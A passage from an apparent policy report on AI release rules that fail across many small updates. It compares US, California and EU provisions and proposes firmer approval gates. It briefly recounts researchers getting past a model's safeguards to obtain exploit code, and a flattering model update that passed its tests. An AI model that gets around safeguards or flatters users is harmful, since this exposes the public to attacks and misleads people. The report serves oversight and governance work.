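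That might work while three companies are building a handful of obviously new models. It doesn't help with the disputed cases in earlier sections, such as Google's Deep Think upgrade, where the developer believed, or found it convenient to believe, that nothing new had happened. Outsiders would also have no written rule to compare with the company's decision, whereas they could argue about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed a safeguard because OpenAI had published its rule.

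Classifying the benchmark is reasonable because a published hacking test would show adversaries what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. But that reason doesn't apply to the definition of an update or the deadline for submitting one. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies not briefed on the framework would know too little about it to opt in.

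The White House framework was still unpublished in the autumn, as CBS News reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration declined to hand over key documents around the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

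Meanwhile, the administration has worked on a second voluntary scheme, the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. By then they also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. An auditor who monitors models continuously might notice an update that nobody submitted for review. But the dates concern the companies' controls, and the announcement does not define a new model.

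### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's strongest intervention came before the framework existed, and under a different power. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, but only as a restricted preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 9 June the company released two products built on one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied.

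On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls. Anthropic had to stop foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The directive took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to selected partners | Released to the public |
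| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Government approves access for a set of US organisations | Still suspended |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available, with wider partner access still under discussion | Available worldwide |

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that this was routine defensive work. It said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named eight of the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test on those.

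Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding work more often. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

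If the old safeguards were that good and the finding that minor, the model's 19 days of unavailability are hard to explain. Officials may have known something that Anthropic left out, or they may have needed time to check a worrying report about a very capable model. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first measure. A government using such a scale could have told Anthropic in advance which score would reopen an approval.

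### Whether a developer can still decline

Critics of the administration saw the June directive as the end of the voluntary scheme. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. Its main evidence besides Anthropic's case is the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and on 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

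The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, but the libertarian Cato Institute made a similar complaint in October. According to the institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate".

The administration can answer that the order forbids a licensing requirement, and that export controls are a separate power it used once, against a model with a reported security problem. The Center for American Progress concedes that this use may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI also said that it limited its preview by agreeing to a request.

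None of these accounts describes a company that refused a request, so nobody outside the government can say what would happen to one that did. A developer that has watched a competitor lose a product for nearly three weeks will probably not want to risk refusing. Opting out is therefore less of a gap for the largest companies than the text of the order suggests. But this pressure works only on a developer that officials are already watching. It doesn't reach a routine update that the developer never mentions, and an official who objects to such an update can't cite a published rule that the developer broke.

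### Approving one model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that government approval of "the model" can mean little. The Brennan Center (2026) described Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic says their shared weights can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert. What a customer can do with the weights depends on the safeguards around them and on which customers Anthropic accepts.

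Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, to a limited set of American organisations. Fable 5, which is much harder to misuse, came back several days later because anyone in the world could sign up for it. Officials were evidently judging the combination of weights, safeguards and users. A change in any of the three can make the earlier judgement wrong.

A test of what the weights can do without safeguards applies to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it need not be repeated for each name. But a test of Fable 5's classifiers is not evidence about Mythos 5, nor is a review of the Glasswing partners' security evidence about the public.

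The executive order's published text doesn't specify whether its benchmark measures a model's cyber ability with safeguards on or off. If they are off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must get the same result. If they are on, Mythos 5 could be a covered model while Fable 5 is not, because Anthropic says Fable 5 offers attackers nothing unique. Measuring without safeguards seems safer, since a jailbreak can remove some of the protection in an afternoon. However, officials would then disregard a developer's safeguards, even good ones that took months to build, when deciding which models to review.

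Safeguards also change more often than weights. Anthropic said it would keep refining the new classifier to interrupt less legitimate work, which is a reasonable aim. But suppose a government approves a model whose classifier blocks 99% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and the developer may make any adjustment that costs no more than half a percentage point. After six adjustments the classifier blocks 96%. Each change was small and had a good reason, but four times as many dangerous requests now get through, and the weights and the name are the same as on the day of approval. (These figures are invented, and no source shows Anthropic doing this.)

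Even the original 99% is less protection than it appears if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, so it might stop an attacker long before the hundredth attempt. Anthropic added that the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help. But the approval then depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring of its users, which it could also change without changing the model.

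After June, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak, so that officials can test them. These promises cover added safeguards better than a series of relaxations, because a jailbreak would not prompt Anthropic to relax its safeguards.

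### Substantial modification in California

Several legal texts outside the executive order do address changed models. Before 2026, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the government's standards institute access to "major new models", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The phrase left open how large a change had to be to count as major. More recent rules address changed models more fully.

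California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The statute doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Each large developer therefore sets its own threshold, which the law then requires it to follow.

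This can work well if the developer chooses a fixed baseline. But a developer could instead define a substantial gain as more than 10 points over the previous release. It could then release the three 8-point upgrades from the first worked example without a new report and plausibly argue that it had complied with the law. The state could punish the developer for ignoring its own definition, but would have more trouble punishing it for choosing a weak one.

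The law is stricter about which models count as frontier models. The threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then improves it in three rounds of 10^25 each. The third round brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. The rule therefore covers models that cross the threshold gradually, but it doesn't help with updates to models already above it, where the disputes have been.

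Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone outside the company, except to outsiders who are mainly developing or evaluating it. Staff can therefore use a heavily modified version for months before the developer has to publish a report. The developer's framework must still cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the private reports to the state described earlier cover the risks of that use.

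### Updated reports in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A provider that signs the code's safety chapter sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

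Under the Code, a signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use. The last would cover a mode like Deep Think even if the weights stayed the same. If the company makes the change deliberately and offers it to customers, it must finish the new assessment before release. SB 53, by contrast, lets a company publish the report and release the product at the same time.

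A developer can still decide that its case holds after a change, as it can under Google's revised framework. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to update the report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The regulator should therefore eventually learn of a long series of small changes, even if none of them seemed important.

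The Code also reduces the work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has normally been through the full assessment. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, and the developer must not know of any other difference likely to increase the risk materially. If the reference model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, a new model that scores 48 may qualify for the reduced requirements, but one that scores 58 does not.

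Comparing each update with a fully assessed version of the model prevents the gradual drift that a moving baseline allows. The comparison works only if the tests measure the right things, and OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not.

The Code, too, only partly covers internal use. Under the Code, signatories should assess risks during development, at points they set in advance, but the Model Report is not due until around the time a model goes on the market. A developer's researchers could therefore use a model internally for a long time before a report is due.

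### When a modified model gets a new provider

The European Commission has also issued guidelines on who bears the duties when one company modifies another's model. If the original developer trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer's duties continue even if it renames the version. A different company can become the provider of the modified model if its changes are large enough, which the guidelines judge mainly by how much computing power the modification used compared with the original training.

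Suppose the line is one third of the original compute, and the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. A modification must then use more than 10^25 operations to count. A company that modifies the model three times, using 4 × 10^24 operations each time, gives these results:

| Modification | Share of original compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 13% |
| Second | 13% | 27% |
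| Third | 13% | 40% |

Each of the three modifications is well below a third, but together they exceed it. The company becomes a provider at the third modification if the regulator adds them up, but never does if the regulator judges each one separately. A company could take advantage of separate judgments by splitting a large project into several small ones, so whether modifications are added together matters as much as the threshold.

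Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before knowing what the new model can do, and an auditor can check the records. But some dangerous changes require very little of it. Replacing Fable 5's safeguards with those of Mythos 5 would take almost no training compute, yet it would give users abilities that Anthropic allows only selected partners to use. A small amount of fine-tuning can also make a model much more willing to answer harmful requests. A compute threshold therefore works better as one of several triggers than as the only definition of a new model.

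### A mandatory review that restarts

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress on 10 November that would make review compulsory. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying it after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Reviewers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, so it could define a substantial modification itself, whereas California leaves the definition to developers.

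The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. These terms would close two of the gaps in the executive order, but a poor definition of a modification would do much more harm. If a developer updates a model every six weeks, every update counts as substantial, and every review takes the full 60 days, the NSA would always have one or two reviews of that model under way. With ten such models, it would be running about 14 reviews at a time, on average.

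Delay could weaken the review requirement, because the bill lets a company deploy a model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. This protects developers from an agency that never responds. But if too many trivial updates count as substantial, overworked reviewers are more likely to miss the deadline for a dangerous one. A developer could benefit without hiding anything, and might cause the backlog just by conscientiously reporting every change. Reviewers would need a way to clear trivial updates, such as a change in emoji style, within an hour.

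The legal texts differ most on small updates and internal use.

| Text | What restarts the duty | A long series of small updates | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not stated | Not addressed | Not addressed, though the framework reportedly limits employees' access during review |
| SB 53 | Deploying a substantially modified version | Caught if the developer's own definition adds changes up | No public report, but private reports to the state |
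| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Largely caught, by six-monthly updates and a fully assessed reference | Partly covered, by assessment during development |
| Commission guidelines on modifiers | A modification that uses a large enough share of the original compute | Caught only if modifications are added together | Not their subject |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Deployment after substantial modifications | Depends on the Commerce Department's definition | Depends on what counts as deployment |

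The first row's entry on employees' access comes from Axios' August account of the framework. Axios reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and that the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. If "employees" means the developer's own staff, the unpublished framework restricts internal use more directly than any of the public texts, but only for a month and only for models that companies volunteer.

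Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state AI laws less strict than itself. If that version passed, courts or regulators would have to compare definitions like California's with the federal one. A state law that restarts a developer's duties after smaller changes to a model might count as stricter, but one that lets developers define those changes themselves would be hard to rank until each developer had published its definition.

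## How to write approval rules that hold across a series of steps

AI developers can borrow from three fields that have spent decades dealing with rules that hold at every step but fail overall. American banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers split their deposits to stay under the limit. Medical device makers can get a product onto the market by showing that it resembles an older one, and the next maker can then compare its product with the newer one. In the 1970s, computer scientists asked whether a series of permitted commands could give someone access to a file they were never meant to have.

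### Splitting a cash deposit

A US bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 might try to avoid the report by depositing half in the morning and half in the afternoon. Federal regulations prevent this by requiring the bank to treat several cash deposits on one business day as a single deposit if it knows they come from the same person.

The total covers only one day, so the customer could pay in $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. In 1986 Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to split transactions in order to evade the report. Structuring is a crime even if the money was legally obtained and each deposit would be legal by itself.

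A bank can add up a customer's deposits without knowing why there were several, but a prosecutor has to prove the customer's purpose. A shop that takes $9,000 a day in cash and banks it every evening has done nothing wrong. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks to pay a casino, because the government hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove that knowledge later the same year.

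AI release rules should rely mainly on cumulative totals, such as the number of users across all of a developer's pilots or the capability gains since the last full evaluation. A developer can calculate these totals without investigating anyone's motives. A clause against deliberately splitting a change into smaller steps to avoid review is still useful for cases the totals miss, such as pilots run by two subsidiaries, but a company that relied on that clause alone would rarely be able to prove a violation.

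### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate, and usually doesn't need a clinical trial. Congress intended high-risk devices to go through a stricter procedure, but the law it passed in 1976 let some of them use 510(k) in the meantime. By December 2012, 36 years later, the FDA still hadn't finished moving them to the stricter procedure, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

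In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain of predicates for DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which the FDA had cleared in 2008, and found 95 different devices. The implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. The GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself.

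The ASR XL reached the market through a chain of comparisons with earlier devices, which ended at three metal hips that surgeons used before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

The Australian joint registry had already reported high rates of repeat surgery for ASR hips in 2007, according to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy eventually recalled the device. Metal-on-metal hips needed repair surgery at least four times as often as traditional ones (UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013)), and more than half a million American patients had them, according to a Lancet study cited by RAPS. Ardaugh and her co-authors thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the ASR was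 doing visibly worse than conventional hips in the Australian registry after nine months.

A recalled device could still serve as a predicate, as long as its maker had withdrawn it voluntarily. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate.

The FDA has a better rule for manufacturers that change their own devices. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends comparing each modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, however many small changes the manufacturer has made since. The manufacturer should assess simultaneous changes "separately, as well as in aggregate". Once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, it should apply again. It must document changes that fall short of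 this, and should describe the relevant ones in its next application.

This guidance isn't binding, and the manufacturer makes the first judgement. It also has a limit that the hip implants expose. The baseline moves to the new device at each clearance, and the FDA may have cleared that device only because it resembled the last one. Suppose a manufacturer applies whenever its device is 12 points away from the last cleared version on some measure, and the FDA accepts each application on likeness alone. After five clearances the device is 60 points from where it started, and nobody has tested any version in patients. (The figures are invented.)

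### What a program can check

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied the general form of this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or remove rights and create or delete rows or columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

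There is a proof that no general procedure can determine, for every set of commands, whether some sequence of permitted commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before.

Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer. Each square of the machine's tape becomes a row. The rights in that row record the symbol on the square and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's state. Another right links each square to the next. Each instruction becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. The forbidden right stands for the machine's final state, so someone obtains it exactly when the machine stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will stop.

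The same paper shows that a procedure does exist if each command performs only one elementary operation. Checking is also possible, at least in principle, if no command can create rows or columns, because the number of possible tables is then finite. A table with three rows, four columns and two rights has 2^24 (about 17 million) possible states, all of which an ordinary laptop can search.

The theorem doesn't imply that every release policy has a loophole or that nobody can check a particular policy. A rule that covers one model, five stages and a few numerical limits is far simpler than an operating system. But the proof depends on being able to create new rows without limit, and companies likewise create new product names, modes and pilots whenever they like. A rule that makes each new item inherit the limits and history of the one it came from removes much of that difficulty.

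The theorem also doesn't address vague words. A program can't explore every consequence of a rule that uses the word "material" until someone defines it, for example as "more than 10 points above the baseline".

In the preprint *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) applied this kind of search to his own software for running AI agents. He modelled the part that permits or blocks an agent's actions, and a program checked all 291 states that the model could reach. None allowed an action without a valid permit. To test the program, he then broke the model in three ways, and the program found the shortest route to each violation (4, 8 and 5 steps). His evidence comes only from his own software, and a search of a model can't show that people obey the rule it represents.

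A company can run a rougher version of this test on rules written in ordinary prose. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) suggests that a developer could hire independent outsiders to attack the framework itself, for example by challenging its main assumptions. Before adopting a release rule, a developer could pay someone to look for a series of permitted steps that ends in a release the rule should have prevented.

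### A baseline that moves only after a full evaluation

The first design principle is to use the cumulative baseline from the earlier worked example, with one condition drawn from the hip implant case. The developer should move the baseline only after a full evaluation, not after a quick comparison that finds a new version similar enough to release.

This requires good records. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* describes how researchers traced 77 meshes back through 771 links by reading individual application summaries, some of which didn't name a predicate. An AI developer should record each version's parent, the changes made to it, and the last fully evaluated ancestor. It also has to keep that ancestor in working order, because when it replaces a test, it needs to run the new test on the ancestor to have a score to compare against. Storing one more model costs little,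 but keeping its tools and safeguards running for a year may be expensive.

The most likely failure is that the test becomes too easy. If the baseline scores 93 out of 100 and the trigger is a gain of more than 10 points, no later version can set it off. The developer can replace the test before the baseline gets that high, or measure the reduction in failures instead. A model that goes from failing 7% of the tasks to failing 3.5% has halved its failures, even though its score rose by only 3.5 points.

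### Triggers that ignore the name

A trigger should depend on facts that stay the same when someone renames the product. The most useful are what the model can do, how many people receive its output, and which tools and permissions it has. Under such a rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "experimental" label would have made no difference. The FDA takes a similar approach to software changes. Its guidance focuses on whether a change introduces a new or modified risk that could cause significant harm, according to the law firm Sidley (2017).

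Approval rules based on exposure should count the people a model reaches rather than accounts, because one business customer may put the model in front of a million people. The count also has to cover all pilots of versions with the same parent model. Otherwise, if full review starts at 1,000 users, product teams will run separate pilots with 990 each, just as some bank customers deposit $9,900 in cash at a time to avoid the report banks file above $10,000.

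Approval rules that hold across a series of steps require more reviews, some of them pointless, and the people who have to submit to them may resist. In 2011 the FDA published draft guidance on changed medical devices, which caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start again, according to the National Law Review. The FDA issued the replacement in 2017 and said it didn't intend any significant change of policy. An AI developer that sends every change to a model's tone to a full review should expect similar resistance from its staff, which is why the short check described earlier matters.

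### Approving one exact version

An approval should identify what it covers precisely enough for a computer to check. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters even one character of the file, the code changes. The developer can hash the model's weights, filters, standing instructions and list of tools, and set its servers to run only approved combinations.

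*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a signed "release manifest" along these lines, which links the capability tests, unresolved findings, access limits, monitoring, plans for restoring an earlier version, the approval and its expiry date. The preprint's experiment sent 84 prompts to each of ten models and measured how safely they answered. It provides no evidence about how a manifest works in a company trying to launch a model.

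An approval should become void after a material change, including one that another reviewer requested. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that place orders. Suppose an agent wants to buy 100 units at $8 each, and a spending check approves the $800 because the limit is $1,000. A data check then finds that the price is out of date and corrects it to $12. The order now costs $1,200, which is over the limit, but the spending check only approved $800. Besanson's remedy is to run every check again on the corrected order before the agent places it.

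The order of the corrections can matter too. Besanson tried two kinds of correction in both orders on 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets, and the results differed in 86. So a safety team may get a different product if it adds a filter after the capability tests rather than before. Besanson used no AI model and calls the work a demonstration of a mechanism, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

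Exact identification is burdensome because even trivial changes alter the hash. The developer therefore needs a list, agreed in advance, of changes that don't void an approval, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the interface. This principle is most likely to fail through that list, since every product team will want its own kind of change included. A hash also doesn't reflect changes outside the files. If the model searches the web, for example, it can find instructions that weren't there during the tests.

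### Separating the proposer from the approver

Whoever wants to release a version shouldn't decide whether the rule applies to it, how to interpret unclear wording, or whether the evidence is good enough. The approver needs a separate reporting line, pay that doesn't depend on launch dates, and access to the raw results as well as the product team's summary. This slows releases, and the approver will sometimes know less about the model than the people who built it.

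Adding more approvers helps less than one might expect if they share a weakness. Eslamimehr derives a bound for several detectors that all have to miss the same danger, and it applies equally well to reviewers. Let *g* be the chance that something blinds all of them at once, such as a misleading summary or pressure from the chief executive. Let *e* be the chance that each one misses the danger otherwise. With *k* reviewers who are independent apart from the shared weakness, the chance that all miss it is at most

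*g* + (1 − *g*) × *e*^*k*.

If *g* is 5% and *e* is 10%, two reviewers miss the danger up to about 6% of the time, and adding a third reduces that rate only to 5.1%. Without the shared weakness, two reviewers would miss it 1% of the time. A company would therefore gain more from adding one reviewer outside its chain of command than from adding a third reviewer inside it.

How the company combines its reviewers' verdicts also matters. If three reviewers each give a score from 0 to 1 and a release needs a total of 2, a version can pass even if one reviewer gives it 0. Besanson shows that a weighted total can override a veto exactly when the pass mark is no higher than the most the other reviewers can award together. If a reviewer is supposed to have a veto, the rule should let them block a release regardless of the total and leave scoring for less serious matters.

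### Treating an unmeasured condition as met

If a rule names an ability that nobody can measure, such as long-range autonomy, its safeguard should apply until the developer shows that the model lacks it. Some harmless models will then have safeguards they don't need.

The likely failure is that the developer adopts a weak test so that the ability no longer counts as unmeasured. Soni's habit of breaking his model on purpose suggests a remedy. Before anyone relies on a test, it should have to detect the ability in some systems known to have it. A test for long-range autonomy, for instance, should give a positive result for a system that has already worked independently for days. If it doesn't, a negative result for a new model is little evidence that the model lacks the ability, and the safeguard stays in place.

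### Exceptions that end by themselves

Every company will sometimes need to make an exception to its rule. For each exception, it should record the model version, the reason, the person who approved it, the number of users affected and an end date. Its servers should withdraw access on that date unless someone renews the exception, because an exception that lasts until someone remembers to cancel it can easily become the normal arrangement.

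When exceptions expire, a forgotten renewal could cut off a hospital or a customer in the middle of a project. A warning a week ahead would prevent most of these interruptions. Repeated renewal is a greater danger, since 26 exceptions of 14 days each cover 364 days. The rule should therefore limit the total time under exceptions for any version and its descendants, so that a new version number doesn't restart the count.

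Soni's software can tighten its own policy automatically, but a person has to approve any change that loosens it. A company could likewise let any engineer end an exception early but only the approver extend one.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) measured how firm existing rules are by assessing the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

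The researchers took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, led by one of them, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. The researchers scored each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), and gave the quotation and reasoning behind each score. Two researchers scored first, and two others reviewed their work. They scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider".

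The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
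| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

Cohere came last overall with 8%. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest for governance, where companies could simply copy one another.

The twelve companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%. But seven scored 10% or less on how often they evaluate their models, and seven scored that low on accounting for improvements made after training, which is how most updates come about. Eight had no executive in charge of risk. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, though OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

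Stelling and colleagues also compared two frameworks with their earlier versions. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 but replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer check whether the required body approved a release. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places.

The low scores need careful interpretation, and I trust the comparisons between specific clauses more than the ranking. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard and marked companies down for discretion, so frameworks written to preserve discretion were bound to score badly. They checked whether each document contained a commitment, without assessing how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore score well with a threshold so high that no model would reach it in time. SaferAI had also helped write the framework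 of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

### Redrafting a weak rule

The following rule is invented, but its language resembles what Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks:

"Before the public launch of a major new model, we will carry out appropriate safety evaluations, which may draw on earlier results. If we identify significant risks, leadership may consider delaying the launch."

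The table replaces it one phrase at a time. Annex A stands for a published list of tests, limits and safeguards.

| Weak wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Before the public launch" | Before anyone outside the named test team uses a version, and before any increase in its users, tools or permissions beyond those approved, |
| "of a major new model" | the evaluation team compares the version, whatever its name, with the last fully evaluated one. A gain of more than 5 points on any test in Annex A requires a full evaluation. So does the passing of six months since the last one. |
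| "we will carry out appropriate safety evaluations" | A full evaluation includes every test in Annex A. If Annex A lists an ability that no accepted test can measure, we treat the version as having it. |
| "which may draw on earlier results" | A result counts only for the exact version tested, unless the evaluation team explains in writing why later changes cannot affect it. |
| "If we identify significant risks" | A version that passes a limit in Annex A must have the safeguards listed beside that limit. |
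| "leadership may consider delaying the launch" | No version reaches new users until the release officer, who does not report to the product team, signs an approval. It names the version, the total number of users, the tools, the safeguards and an expiry date. |

The last row changes the most. If nobody does anything, the launch goes ahead under the weak rule but waits under the new one. A product team that wants to launch therefore has to bring its version to the release officer, who no longer needs to find out about it independently.

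The new rule also passes the two-part test for loopholes described at the start. Suppose the aim is that every version in use outside the test team has a current approval that matches it, and scores no more than 5 points above a fully evaluated version on any listed test. This is true before the company releases anything. If it is true before a step the rule permits, it is still true afterwards, because a new version, a new tool or more users would each need a matching approval. Time passing also counts as a step, and when an approval expires the company must renew it or withdraw the version. The aim is therefore still met after any number of permitted steps.

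That rules out the day-29 swap, the 8-point upgrades and the 50 separate pilots. But the proof covers only the stated aim. If Annex A has no test for flattery, a flattering model can pass, as GPT-4o did. The release officer can sign carelessly, and the company can still amend the rule, which is why notice periods matter. The 5-point figure is also arbitrary, and a developer would have to choose its own after measuring how much its scores vary between identical runs.

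### An emergency path for urgent fixes

The best objection to strict gates is that they delay repairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault in a released model harms 100 users an hour. It would harm 24,000 people during an ordinary ten-day review of the fix, but only 300 during a three-hour emergency approval. If the hurried fix had a 2% chance of introducing a new fault that harms 5,000 people before anyone notices, the expected total for the emergency path would rise to 400, still far below 24,000. But if the new fault could harm 5 million people, the same 2% chance would add 100,000, and the slow review would be safer. An emergency path therefore has to limit how many people receive the fix at first.

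The FDA makes similar allowances for software in medical devices. RAPS reported that under the agency's draft guidance, a manufacturer typically wouldn't need a new clearance for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns a device to its last cleared specifications.

For an AI developer, the path could work like this:

1. Any engineer on duty may immediately switch off a tool, reduce the number of users, take the model offline or restore an earlier version whose approval is still valid.
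2. If that isn't enough, the product team may propose a fix for one named fault. The fix may not add abilities, tools or users.
3. A reviewer on call, from outside the product team, runs a short set of tests on the fixed version and decides within three hours. If the reviewer doesn't answer, the team can use only the measures in step 1.
4. The fix goes to 5% of users for the first six hours, then to the rest if monitoring finds nothing new.
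5. The ordinary review starts the next working day. If the release officer hasn't approved the fix within 14 days, the servers restore the last approved version or take the model offline.
6. The company records each use of the path and reports it to the board's safety committee within two days.

The first step needs no approval because it mostly reduces what the model can do, but it still carries some risk. A new filter may stop a security team from repairing its own systems. An earlier version of the model may have the same fault as the one it replaces, as happened when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. The engineer should therefore record these measures too, and the ordinary review should cover them.

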